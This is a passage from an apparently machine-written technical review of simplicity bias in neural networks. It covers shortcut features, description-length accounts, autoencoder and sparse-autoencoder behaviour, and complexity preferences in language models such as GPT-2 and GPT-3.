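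They built datasets in which the complexity of each feature is known. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces needed to form a boundary between the two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one piece is enough. In a five-slab feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands. One dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label.

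To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once had no effect on the predictions, while shuffling the linear feature reduced them to chance. The result was the same with 249 slab features. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature from the data, the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy, so they could learn the slabs.

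Image networks did the same in a task where each picture in one class showed a handwritten 0 above a car, and each picture in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one, GoogLeNet, was 95.4 per cent accurate when given only the vehicles.

This preference makes a network fragile, because changing one feature slightly is enough to change its answer. A classifier that used all 50 features would be much harder to fool. Even with two common remedies, training on deliberately disturbed inputs and combining several networks, the networks in these experiments still ignored every slab feature.

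The preference can also reduce accuracy on ordinary test data. Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a network using it alone could get at most 95 per cent right. They paired it with seven-slab features, any one of which was enough to get 100 per cent right. The networks still used only the linear feature and got about 95 per cent right. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and weight decay didn't help.

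Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used these artificial datasets, in which the features are obvious, because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". The paper defines the term for networks with one hidden layer. Shah and colleagues offer their explanation of failures on real photographs only as a conjecture.

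### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network's choice of feature depends on how much data it has. They treat the network as if it were looking for the shortest two-part description of the training labels. With N examples, a rule costs

L(rule) + N × (average bits per label once the rule is known)

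A simple rule has a small first term. A more accurate rule has a smaller second term, which matters more as N grows. The complex rule becomes the cheaper one when N passes

N* = [L(complex) − L(simple)] / [bits per label under simple − bits per label under complex]

In one task, a network has to decide whether a handwritten digit is below 5. The digit's shape always matches the answer, but its colour matches only 75 per cent of the time, so colour alone leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label. If recognising shapes took 2,000 more bits to describe than recognising colours, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 examples. The trained networks did rely on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had many.

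A second task had the opposite outcome. Here the digit's shape gave the right answer only 85 per cent of the time, and colour by itself gave no information, because red meant "high" in half the pictures and "low" in the other half. A column of pixels at the edge showed which half a picture belonged to, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use this cue. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on shape. With more data, they learned the patterns and came to depend on them, though the patterns would be useless in any new setting. A limited amount of data can therefore keep a network from relying on complicated but unreliable cues, and a large amount can move it away from simple ones.

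Across many versions of the tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change, probably because the theory covers only rules that use one kind of feature each. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

Nobody can calculate the true description length of a rule like "recognise the digit", so Marty and colleagues estimated it with prequential coding. They trained a network on a few examples, used it to encode the labels of the next batch, retrained it on all the examples so far, and repeated the process. Their estimate of the rule's length was the number of bits this took beyond what the fully trained network would have needed. On this measure, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

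The measure therefore comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it has to predict. The high correlation shows that a feature's predictive accuracy and the speed at which a network learns it separately together determine which feature the network uses when both are available. It doesn't show that the chosen feature is simple by any independent standard. A proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports the method but has the same limitation. It shows that the extra bits are an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, but only relative to the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces.

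Marty and colleagues' account fits Shah and colleagues' results surprisingly well. When every feature predicts the label perfectly, a complex feature saves no bits over a simple one, so no amount of data should make the network switch to it. In the experiment with the unreliable linear feature, the slabs saved only about 0.1 bits per example, because the linear feature already determined nine labels in ten. Without the linear feature, they saved a full bit per example. The switch to the slabs could therefore need up to ten times as much data as learning them on their own. Marty and colleagues didn't test these datasets, so this is still a prediction.

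### Tasks that suit more complicated functions

Shortcuts are one case where a different bias might work better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for other cases by changing the activation function, the fixed function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The ReLU is the usual choice, and ReLU networks with random weights nearly always compute simple functions.

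They represented the activation function as a line with about 50 adjustable bends. An inner loop trained a network from scratch with the current shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve performance on examples held back from training. Repeating this with new random weights and new subsets of the data gave a shape that suited the task rather than one network. To measure complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up the changes in the network's output along the way.

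In image classification, the search for a better activation function barely improved results. Starting from the ReLU, it produced a smoother function very close to the GeLU, which engineers already use widely. Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers had arrived at this design by trial and error, largely on image tasks.

The results changed when the network had to output the class as a number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven. The learned activation functions were now irregular and clearly beat the ReLU. More complex networks also tended to be more accurate, which was not true when they sorted the same images into classes. Spreadsheet-like data gave a similar result. Ordinary networks often do worse on such data than decision trees, which split the data by one column at a time and can change their answer abruptly. Learned activation functions closed this gap over 16 datasets. The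 best level of complexity varied, and the ReLU's preference for simple functions worked well on some of the datasets.

Learned activation functions gave the largest improvements on arithmetic with remainders. Networks often memorise the training examples of such tasks long before they do well on new examples, a delay known as grokking. A network learned one version about ten times faster with a learned, wave-like activation function than with the ReLU. Across 22 tasks of this type, networks using a single activation function trained on all of them averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.9 per cent for the ReLU.

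Teney and colleagues also used pictures that combined a digit with a photograph. A ReLU network used only the digit and did no better than chance when the photograph alone gave the answer. Different activation functions could shift the network's preference towards the digit or the photograph. But finding these functions required validation pictures in which only the desired feature was informative, so someone had to know which feature was the shortcut. If training went on long enough, the network also returned to relying mainly on the digit.

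These experiments used small, plain networks, and complexity doesn't fully explain their accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, ReLU networks and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same level of complexity. These results are compatible with those of Goldblum and colleagues, who found that networks designed for images also generalised on spreadsheet-like data. They claim that a simplicity bias helps on a wide range of data, which can be true even if another bias would help more on some of it.

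### Whether theory supports a preference for simple functions

If the best level of complexity varies from task to task, a general argument for simple functions would have to come from theory. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theory provides such an argument only for simple classes of functions. Its guarantees depend on the capacity of the class, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. A class of ten extremely complicated functions has a low capacity, so it gets a strong guarantee. The class of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number but infinite capacity, so it gets no guarantee.

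The classical guarantee doesn't apply to large networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which networks fitted randomly labeled images almost perfectly, so the class of functions that training can reach must be very flexible.

Compression-based generalisation bounds seem to supply the missing theorem for simple individual functions. For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on n random examples by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). To cover many functions at once, we can divide a small permitted probability of failure, δ, among them, giving each function h a share P(h). The shares must add up to no more than 1. Solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

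true error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

Goldblum and colleagues set P(h) to roughly 2^(−K(h)), so functions with shorter descriptions get stronger guarantees. Suppose the 64 visible rows of the lamp table are independent random draws and δ is 5 per cent. A rule that fits all 64 rows and takes three bits to state, such as "the lamp follows the third switch", has a true error rate of at most 20 per cent. For a rule that also fits every row but takes 64 bits, the limit is 61 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent error rate expected from tossing a coin.

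This guarantee applies to individual functions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that it holds for any P fixed before seeing the data. A perverse code could give short descriptions to irregular tables and long ones to one-switch rules, and the irregular tables would then get the strong guarantees. The proof works because few functions can have short codes, whatever those functions are like, and in that respect it resembles the classical argument about small classes. They add that the bound is useful only if functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem.

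The point about the code is right, but the assumption matters less after training. Anyone can then measure how far the network compresses and how well the compressed version fits, and the guarantee follows without assuming that the world is simple. The bound still doesn't explain why compressible networks fit real data so well. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the world is simple, that people collect data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, and that particular fields have their own kinds of structure. Teney and colleagues' results favour the last explanation, since the best bias differed between tasks.

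The bounds guarantee lower error rates when networks can be compressed further. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gave the first useful guarantees for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, but described them as "far from tight". By the formula above, compressing its example network, which has 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error, to 30 KiB would guarantee an error rate of at most about 37 per cent. The compression methods available then left networks about ten times larger than that, which raises the limit to about 94 per cent. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports that a later method lowered the limit to 40.9 per cent for another ImageNet network.

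*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models, and *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters. The later paper notes that the models covered by the earlier guarantees generated poor text, because compressing them enough required large changes to their training. Such a guarantee applies to the compressed model, which may behave differently from the original.

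All these bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. A network that relies on a digit's colour can have a short description and a strong guarantee, but the guarantee no longer applies once the colours change.

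## What autoencoders learn when many functions fit

The identity function, which returns every input unchanged, is the one function that gives an autoencoder the right answer even when conditions change. A network with a narrow internal code can't compute it, while one with a wide code can compute both the identity and countless other functions that reproduce the training examples but alter every other input.

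Some of an autoencoder's preferences among these functions emerge from training itself, while others come from a penalty that a designer added to the training objective. A penalty reflects what the designer counts as simple, so only the preferences that emerge without one are evidence about the networks themselves. Autoencoders are also relevant to the comparison with people because one variant, the divergent autoencoder, is a model of human category learning.

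### High-variance directions first

A linear autoencoder multiplies its input by one grid of weights to get the code and by a second grid to rebuild the input. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, adapted the equations for linear networks to this case. They split the data into independent directions of variation, each with its own variance λ. Let w be the share of a direction that reaches the output. If the encoder and decoder weights for that direction start equal and small, then

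τ dw/dt = 2λw(1 − w)

Every direction has the same target, w = 1, so a direction's variance affects only how fast the network learns it. In a direction with variance λ, w grows from 0.001 to one half in a time of about 3.45τ/λ. If two directions have variances 9 and 1, the network learns the first in one ninth of the time. When it reproduces half of the first direction, it reproduces only 0.2 per cent of the second.

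Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026) prove in *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* that the same kind of curve, with a rate proportional to the variance, holds for very wide codes when the encoder and decoder share their weights. They find that the network can get stuck before reaching the best solution for some other combinations of code width, data and starting weights.

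*The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) reports that nonlinear autoencoders with one small hidden layer also learn the directions one after another. But *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) describes networks with an eight-number code that learned the 13 directions of highest variance mostly at the same time. These networks were trained on patterns from the Ising model, a grid of up and down arrows used in physics. The directions may have been learned together because large and small patterns in this data follow similar learning curves.

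High variance also doesn't make a pattern simple. Recording a measurement in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000, so a linear autoencoder learns it far sooner, even though the pattern is no simpler.

When the code is narrow, with only k numbers, the reconstruction error is smallest if the network keeps the k directions of highest variance, known as the principal directions. Any method that minimises the error will therefore keep them, without needing a bias towards them. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) explains that the encoder can still mix the k numbers in any reversible way, provided that the decoder undoes the mixing. The network therefore learns the space that the principal directions span, but not the directions themselves. Adding a penalty on squared weights makes it possible to recover the directions from the decoder.

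Designers can also strengthen the preference for high variance by using a denoising autoencoder, which gets a corrupted input and has to rebuild the clean one. Pretorius and colleagues show that in the linear case w settles at λ/(λ + ε), where λ is the variance in a given direction and ε measures the noise. With ε = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its strength, one with variance 1 keeps half, and one with variance 0.1 keeps 9 per cent.

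### One picture and two simple functions

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) used a single 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 7 to train networks without a narrow code. The identity function fits this example perfectly, and so does the constant function that outputs the 7 whatever the input.

The identity and the constant function are each simple by a different measure. The identity has the shorter program, because it only has to copy its input, while a program for the constant function has to contain the picture of the 7. The constant function is less sensitive, since changing the input never changes its output but always changes the identity's. It also has lower rank, because its output doesn't vary, while the identity on 784 pixels has the highest possible rank, 784.

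The networks' behaviour on unfamiliar pictures depended on their architecture:

| Network | After one picture | After 60,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | Noise, except where the input resembles the 7 | Copies digits, fails on other patterns |
| Fully connected, deep | Close to the constant function | Copies digits, fails on other patterns |
| Convolutional, up to about 5 layers | Close to the identity | Not shown |
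| Convolutional, 20 layers | Constant function | Reasonably close to the identity |

For the one-layer fully connected network, Zhang and colleagues prove that training ends on

f(x) = Π∥(x) + RΠ⊥(x)

Π∥(x) is the part of the input that lies along the training example, Π⊥(x) is the part at right angles to it, and R is a random grid that comes from the starting weights. Suppose each picture has only two pixels and the training example is (1, 0). Two of the network's four weights multiply the second pixel, which is 0, so they can't affect the training error. Gradient descent leaves those two at their random starting values and corrects the other two. Given the new picture (1, 1), the network outputs (1, 0) with a random number added to each pixel.

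For the real picture, describing this function would require listing hundreds of thousands of random weights, so it is not simple by any of the measures above. But the noise is only left over from the start of training. In *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (Radhakrishnan, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the weights of a one-layer network start at zero instead. R is then zero too, and a linear network can output only multiples of its training example, or mixtures if there are several. With one example, the function now has rank 1, although the data, the architecture and the training method are the same.

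Deeper fully connected networks moved towards the constant function. Purely linear ones did too, although extra linear layers don't enlarge the set of functions a network can compute. The effect of depth in linear networks must therefore come from the starting weights or the course of training. This effect fits the low-rank bias of deep linear networks, since a linear map of rank 1 can only output multiples of one image.

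In a convolutional network, each unit sees only a small patch of the previous layer, and every position uses the same weights. With patches of 5 by 5 pixels, one picture provides hundreds of examples of the same task, outputting the pixel at the centre of the patch. A single layer for grey pictures has only 25 weights, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it learns the identity if the patches vary enough. In practice, networks of up to about five layers came close to the identity, apart from flaws at the edges. One of them also copied pictures four times as wide as the 7 it was trained on, though it did worse on very small ones.

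However, the shallow networks could not have learned the constant function. A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it can locate a pixel only by its distance from the picture's edges. With these filters, that information travels two pixels per layer. After five layers it has travelled ten pixels, which doesn't reach the middle of a picture 28 pixels wide. Given a blank input, such a network must therefore assign all the central pixels the same value, and it can't produce the middle of a 7.

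A 20-layer network can compute both functions, but after training on one picture of a 7, it computed the constant one. That function is surprisingly complicated, because the network has to build the 7 inwards from the edges over many layers. The random starting weights may explain why the network learns it anyway. Before training, a 20-layer network's random filters blur the picture so much that a simple classifier can't use the result after the sixth layer. Ignoring the input may therefore be easier to learn than restoring it. Networks of intermediate depth learned neither function and behaved like edge detectors.

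The number of weights had a different effect from the number of layers. Five-layer networks with 1,024 channels (about 25 million weights in each middle layer) still copied new pictures well. Those with three channels often lost the centre of the picture. Larger filters made the copies blurrier, and networks with filters that covered the whole picture learned the constant function.

More data helped every network that Zhang and colleagues tested. After training on 60,000 digits, the fully connected networks and the 20-layer convolutional one all copied new digits well, but only the convolutional one also came close to the identity function on other kinds of picture. Some pixels near the edge are black in every digit, so no number of digits determines what the output should be when those pixels change. A convolutional network applies what it learned elsewhere in the image to those pixels because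 it treats all positions alike, but nothing in a fully connected network's design makes it do so.

No single measure of simplicity predicts all these results. Program length favours the identity, which the deep networks did not learn from one picture. Sensitivity and rank favour the constant function, which the shallow convolutional networks couldn't compute. No measure favours noise. The claim that networks learn "the simplest function that fits the data" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the architecture and starting weights.

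### Training pictures as attractors

A network can appear to have learned the identity function when it has memorised its training set. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler repeatedly fed an autoencoder's output back in as input. The identity function would return the same picture every time. One network, trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, could produce what looked like copies of new digits after a single pass, but after many passes the new digits had turned into training digits.

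A training picture that pulls in nearby inputs like this is called an attractor. Whether a picture is an attractor depends on how steep the function is around it. Suppose the input is a single number, the training example is 1, and the function is a straight line with slope 0.5 near that point. An input of 1.2 gives 1.1, which gives 1.05, then 1.025, and so on towards 1. The identity has slope 1, so nothing moves, and with a slope of 2 the values would move away from 1. With many pixels, a picture is an attractor if all the eigenvalues of the function's matrix of slopes there are smaller than 1 in size.

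In their main example, a network with ten layers of 1,024 units learned 500 small photographs from ImageNet, and all 500 became attractors. The researchers then started from 60,000 other inputs, including new photographs and random noise, and found no other attractors. Although the training objective does not require it, training examples became attractors with several activation functions, optimisers and ranges of starting weights, whenever the training error became low enough.

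Larger networks memorise more strongly. In the 2019 experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, wider and deeper networks recovered training digits in fewer passes. A 14-layer network that had learned 20 digits turned arbitrary pictures into one of those digits in a single pass. Convolutional autoencoders needed depth to memorise. The researchers prove that linear convolutional autoencoders can memorise only if they have enough layers for every output pixel to depend on every input pixel, which agrees with the results for the single 7.

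They describe the memorising function as simpler than the other functions the network could have learned, in the sense that it is fairly flat around each training example, so small changes to the input have little effect. But a complete description of it has to include all the training pictures, which a description of the identity function doesn't need. Their results support a bias towards low sensitivity near the training data much better than a bias towards short programs.

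### Low-rank codes from extra layers

An autoencoder's internal code can also be simple or complicated. In *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder*, Jing, Zbontar and LeCun (2020) placed several extra linear layers between the encoder and the decoder. As in other linear networks, these layers change how the network learns but not what it can compute.

They tested this on pictures of a single square or circle. Seven numbers describe each picture: three for colour, two for position, one for size and one for shape. The code could use up to 32 dimensions. With two extra layers, the network reconstructed the pictures very well and used close to seven dimensions. An ordinary autoencoder used many more, as did autoencoders with a penalty on the size of the code's values.

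The effect depends on how the extra layers learn. It weakened when Jing and colleagues froze these layers at their random starting weights, and it vanished when they put nonlinear units between them. Sun, Thilak and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks*, explain it as a process in which the strong get stronger. With N extra layers, a direction that already has strength σ in their combined grid learns at a rate proportional to

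Nσ^(2(N−1)/N)

If one direction is twice as strong as another and gets the same training signal, both grow equally fast in a network with one layer. With two layers, the stronger one grows twice as fast, and with very many layers, almost four times as fast. In these deeper networks, the strong directions remove most of the error before the weak ones can grow much.

The number of layers matters. Sun and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a 128-dimensional code on data with eight true dimensions plus noise. Without extra layers, the code's rank stayed high throughout training. With ordinary starting weights, four layers didn't reliably reduce the rank of the combined matrix, and 24 or more nearly stopped the network from learning. They had to change the starting weights and learning rates to get a stable rank of eight.

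Low-rank codes helped most when labels were scarce. A classifier trained on only ten labelled digits had an error rate of 12.0 per cent with Jing and colleagues' codes, compared with 31.4 per cent with codes from an ordinary autoencoder. With 60,000 labels, the error rate was 1.9 per cent with either. On small colour photographs, Sun and colleagues found that codes with 20 to 35 dimensions were best for classification, while the full 128 were best for generating new pictures.

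These codes clearly show a simplicity bias that comes from training, but they are simple only in having few dimensions. The encoder that turns a picture into seven numbers can still be a very complicated function. Ordinary autoencoders lack this bias, or have much less of it, so an engineer has to build it in by adding the layers.

### Description length as the objective

A designer can instead make simplicity part of what the network has to minimise. Hinton and Zemel, in *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, treat an autoencoder as a way of sending pictures. The sender transmits the code, followed by the differences between the real picture and the decoder's reconstruction, so that the receiver can restore the picture exactly. The total cost is

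cost of the code + cost of the differences + cost of the decoder's weights

The sender sends the decoder only once, so Hinton and Zemel leave out its description length, assuming that there is so much data that it becomes negligible. In the two-part formula L(H) + L(D | H), the decoder is the hypothesis H, so they are dropping L(H). The objective therefore favors short descriptions of the pictures but does not favor simple decoders.

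Principal components analysis and clustering are older methods that are special cases. Principal components analysis keeps the directions of highest variance, which limits how many numbers the code has but not how many bits each number takes. Clustering replaces each picture with one of m templates, so the code takes at most log₂ m bits.

Hinton and Zemel also found that committing to the single best code is wasteful. If two codes describe a picture equally well, the sender can let a random bit choose between them. Suppose that bit belongs to another message that the sender has to transmit anyway. The receiver can work out afterwards which bit made the choice, so the choice saves one bit. In general, if code i has a total cost of E_i bits and the sender uses it with probability p_i, the true average cost is

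F = Σ p_i E_i + Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The average net message length is lowest when p_i is proportional to 2^(−E_i). If two codes are 10 and 11 bits long, the sender should use the shorter one two-thirds of the time. The average net length is then about 9.4 bits, compared with 10 bits if the sender always uses the shorter code.

One of their tests used 200 small pictures of curves, each determined by five random heights. The code units formed four groups of six, and the network picked one unit from each group. Each group learned to represent the height of one segment of the curve. New pictures took about 18 bits for the differences and 7 for the code. When all 24 units formed a single group, the code took only 4 bits but the differences took 36. Principal components analysis with 24 units had slightly smaller differences but a much longer code. Minimizing the description length therefore led to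 a sensible breakdown of the curves, although the researchers had helped by choosing the number of groups.

Variational autoencoders use the same accounting. Gregor, Danihelka and colleagues (2014), in *Deep AutoRegressive Networks*, write the cost of a code h for an input x as

L(h) = −log₂ p(h) + log₂ q(h | x)

where p(h) is the probability of the code before anyone sees the input and q(h | x) is the probability that the encoder picks it for this input. Suppose there are eight equally likely codes. If the encoder always picks the same one for a given picture, the cost is 3 bits. If it picks evenly between two, the cost is 2 bits. If it picks evenly among all eight, the cost is zero, but the code then carries no information about the picture. Training minimises the average of this cost plus the cost of the differences, so the network has to pay for every bit of detail that it keeps.

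Such codes can be efficient. Gregor and colleagues' own network had just nine on-off units in its code, and it modelled handwritten digits almost as well as a mixture of 500 templates. Identifying one of 500 templates also takes about nine bits (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). A code that uses few bits can still be complex when measured by its rank. Jing and colleagues note that variational autoencoders use all the available dimensions of the code, so their codes don't have low rank.

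The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) presents compression as the common principle behind nearly all such methods. That may be a good way to organise the field, but when a designer chose the objective because it compresses, the network's compression is not evidence of an inherent bias.

### Sparse codes

A sparse autoencoder can have more numbers in its code than in its input, but only a few of them may be nonzero for any one input. *Position* (2025) contrasts this with the usual narrow code. A common training objective is

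‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, the z_i are the numbers in the code and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a wide code could simply pass the input through.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders mainly to interpret language models. They train one on a model's internal values and hope that each number in the code, called a feature, will correspond to one concept. For the word "Canada", for example, the active concepts might include "country", "North America" and "starts with C" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Sparse but Wrong*).

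Sparsity only approximates description length, and Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose minimising description length directly. If L₀ features out of D are active and each value takes B bits, the code takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits, because the sender has to say which features are active as well as how strongly. For one sparse autoencoder trained on the language model GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 internal values directly would take 5,376 bits.

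At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could contain a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula gives about 2,006 bits for this dictionary. They report 13,993 because they multiply the 7 bits by the number of bits needed to identify the feature, instead of adding the two. The ordinary sparse autoencoder still has the shortest code, but by a smaller margin than they report, and it has the advantage of not having to reproduce the values exactly.

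They then compared sparse autoencoders that reconstructed handwritten digits equally well. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small dots and fragments, while very wide dictionaries with few active features learned something close to whole digits. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

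Minimising description length can also prevent needless splitting of features. Suppose concepts A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or it can have three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version is sparser, with 0.75 active features on average instead of 1, but its description is longer, at 2.43 bits instead of 2. If A and B occur together 45 per cent of the time, the three-feature version needs 1.57 bits and becomes the better choice. A sparsity penalty favours the three-feature version in both cases.

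### How the design determines the features

Too strong a preference for sparse codes can produce false features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average. A sparse autoencoder that could use 11 at a time found all the true features. One that could use only 5 learned mixtures, in which each feature included parts of others that tended to occur with it. The mixtures had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. Because training reduces this error, it moves away from the true features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens even if it starts with them.

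Limits that were too loose also led to mixtures, but many features were still correct. A network that began training with too loose a limit learned the true features when the limit was tightened to 11, but one that began with too strict a limit never fully recovered. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the researchers looked for the limit at which the learned features overlap least. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, this coincided with the limit at which the features did best in separate tests. By this standard, most sparse autoencoders in common use are too sparse.

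The choice of activation function also matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design assumes something about how a model arranges its concepts. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK keeps the k largest features for each input. It can separate some concepts that a flat boundary can't, but it assumes that all concepts need the same number of dimensions. That assumption seems wrong for language models, which represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions and some other concepts along a single line. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder that allows for concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and for concepts with different numbers of dimensions, and it found concepts that the others missed. They don't expect any design to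 be best for all data.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that even what counts as success depends on such assumptions. If we assume concepts are directions, an autoencoder captures a curved concept by finding a fixed group of directions whose combinations contain the curve, but if we assume they are points, it has to place landmarks along the curve.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length to compare ordinary sparse codes with codes whose features switch on in blocks. Identifying the active features takes fewer bits with blocks. Picking 8 blocks of four features from 1,000 takes about 64 bits, while picking any 32 features from 4,000 takes about 265. But blocks restrict which features can be active together. In the paper's experiments on visual concepts, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions.

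Even with the design fixed, the training objective doesn't determine which features an autoencoder learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both runs. TopK autoencoders varied more between runs than ReLU autoencoders with the usual penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

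The disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear from run to run account for most of the reconstruction. The unstable features contribute little and lie within low-rank spaces that do reappear. Sparse autoencoders thus share some of the ambiguity of linear ones, where the data determine the space that the code covers but not the individual directions within it.

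## Simplicity in language models: what they compute and what they say

The function a language model computes can be simple even when the explanations it writes are not. There is good evidence that what language models compute is biased toward simplicity, but much weaker evidence that what they write is.

### Number sequences and repeated strings

Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences whose complexity they could calculate. They built small formulas from the number 2, the position i in the sequence (starting from 0) and three operations: addition, multiplication and whole-number division. Each formula is a tree with an operation at every branching point. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. For example, (2 + i) × i uses two operations and gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They fed the sequences to GPT-3 digit by digit and cut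 each one off after 30 digits, because every extra digit lowers the probability GPT-3 assigns to the whole sequence.

The probability of a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. Davinci, the largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than the much smaller Ada did. Davinci's predictions also improved faster than Ada's as more of a sequence appeared.

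Like any such score, this one depends on the language. The squares 0, 1, 4, 9 take one operation, i × i. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 take four operations, because the language has no symbol for 1, which must be written as 2 divided by 2. So 1, 4, 9, 16 counts as more complicated than 0, 3, 8, 15, though it must be far more common in print. GPT-3 learned from text, so some of its preference for simple sequences could come from familiarity.

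To test whether a bias toward simplicity exists before training, Goldblum and colleagues randomly initialized GPT-2, a smaller predecessor, a million times and had each untrained network generate one string of ten 0s and 1s. Here a string's complexity is the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. Strings with low scores were again exponentially more common. Trained language models tend to repeat themselves, and part of that tendency evidently exists before training.

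A second test used 100,000 strings of 100 digits from each source. Strings made by fair coin tosses had a mean complexity of 98.36.

| GPT-2 version | Mean complexity, random weights | Mean complexity, after training on text |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Random weights lower the mean by less than 0.4, and training lowers it by a further 37 to 52, so on this measure training contributes about a hundred times as much as the architecture. The mean understates the untrained network's bias, though. A fair coin produces 100 zeros in a row about once in 10^30 attempts, and that string could become a billion times more likely without noticeably changing the mean. But the untrained bias may also be rather superficial, since random weights probably favour one of the two digits slightly, whatever came before, and even a weighted coin gives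 more repetitive strings than a fair one.

The reported test statistics imply that the trained models' scores are spread around their mean almost as widely as the scale allows. This suggests that the models mostly either repeated a short block or wrote something irregular, with little in between. Training the same networks on patternless text would show whether the regularity of ordinary text caused the change.

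GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, and there seems to be no direct repeat of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports what looks like the opposite result, though also on older models. It compared the probabilities that ten models gave to sentences with deeply and shallowly nested grammar. The deeply nested sentences were 1.40 times as likely as the shallow ones with GPT-2 Small (2019), and 1.50 times as likely with Mistral 7B (2023).

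These ratios are presumably per word, since a long sentence as a whole is far less probable than a short one. Deeply nested sentences tend to be long, and later words have more context to make them predictable, which could account for much of the effect. However, small models trained in the same study on artificial data, where every depth was equally common, still gave deeper sentences too much probability. Grammatical depth is a different measure from program length or repetition, so both findings can be right. Together they rule out the claim that language models favour simplicity in every sense.

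### Why transformers find parity hard

Sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that change the output, gives more consistent results. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory. With widely spread random weights, both were less sensitive than a table of outputs filled in by coin tosses, and transformers were much less so. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both had low sensitivity and the gap between them was smaller.

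The difference remained after training. The study trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they had memorised every one. Sensitivity rose in both during training but ended much lower in the transformers. Transformers also did better when the true rule was the parity of four of the 40 bits. Even with a tenth of the training labels wrong, they learned such rules almost perfectly, while LSTMs fitted the errors and did badly on new strings. LSTMs do better on the parity of all the bits, because they can compute it with one bit of memory that flips at every 1.

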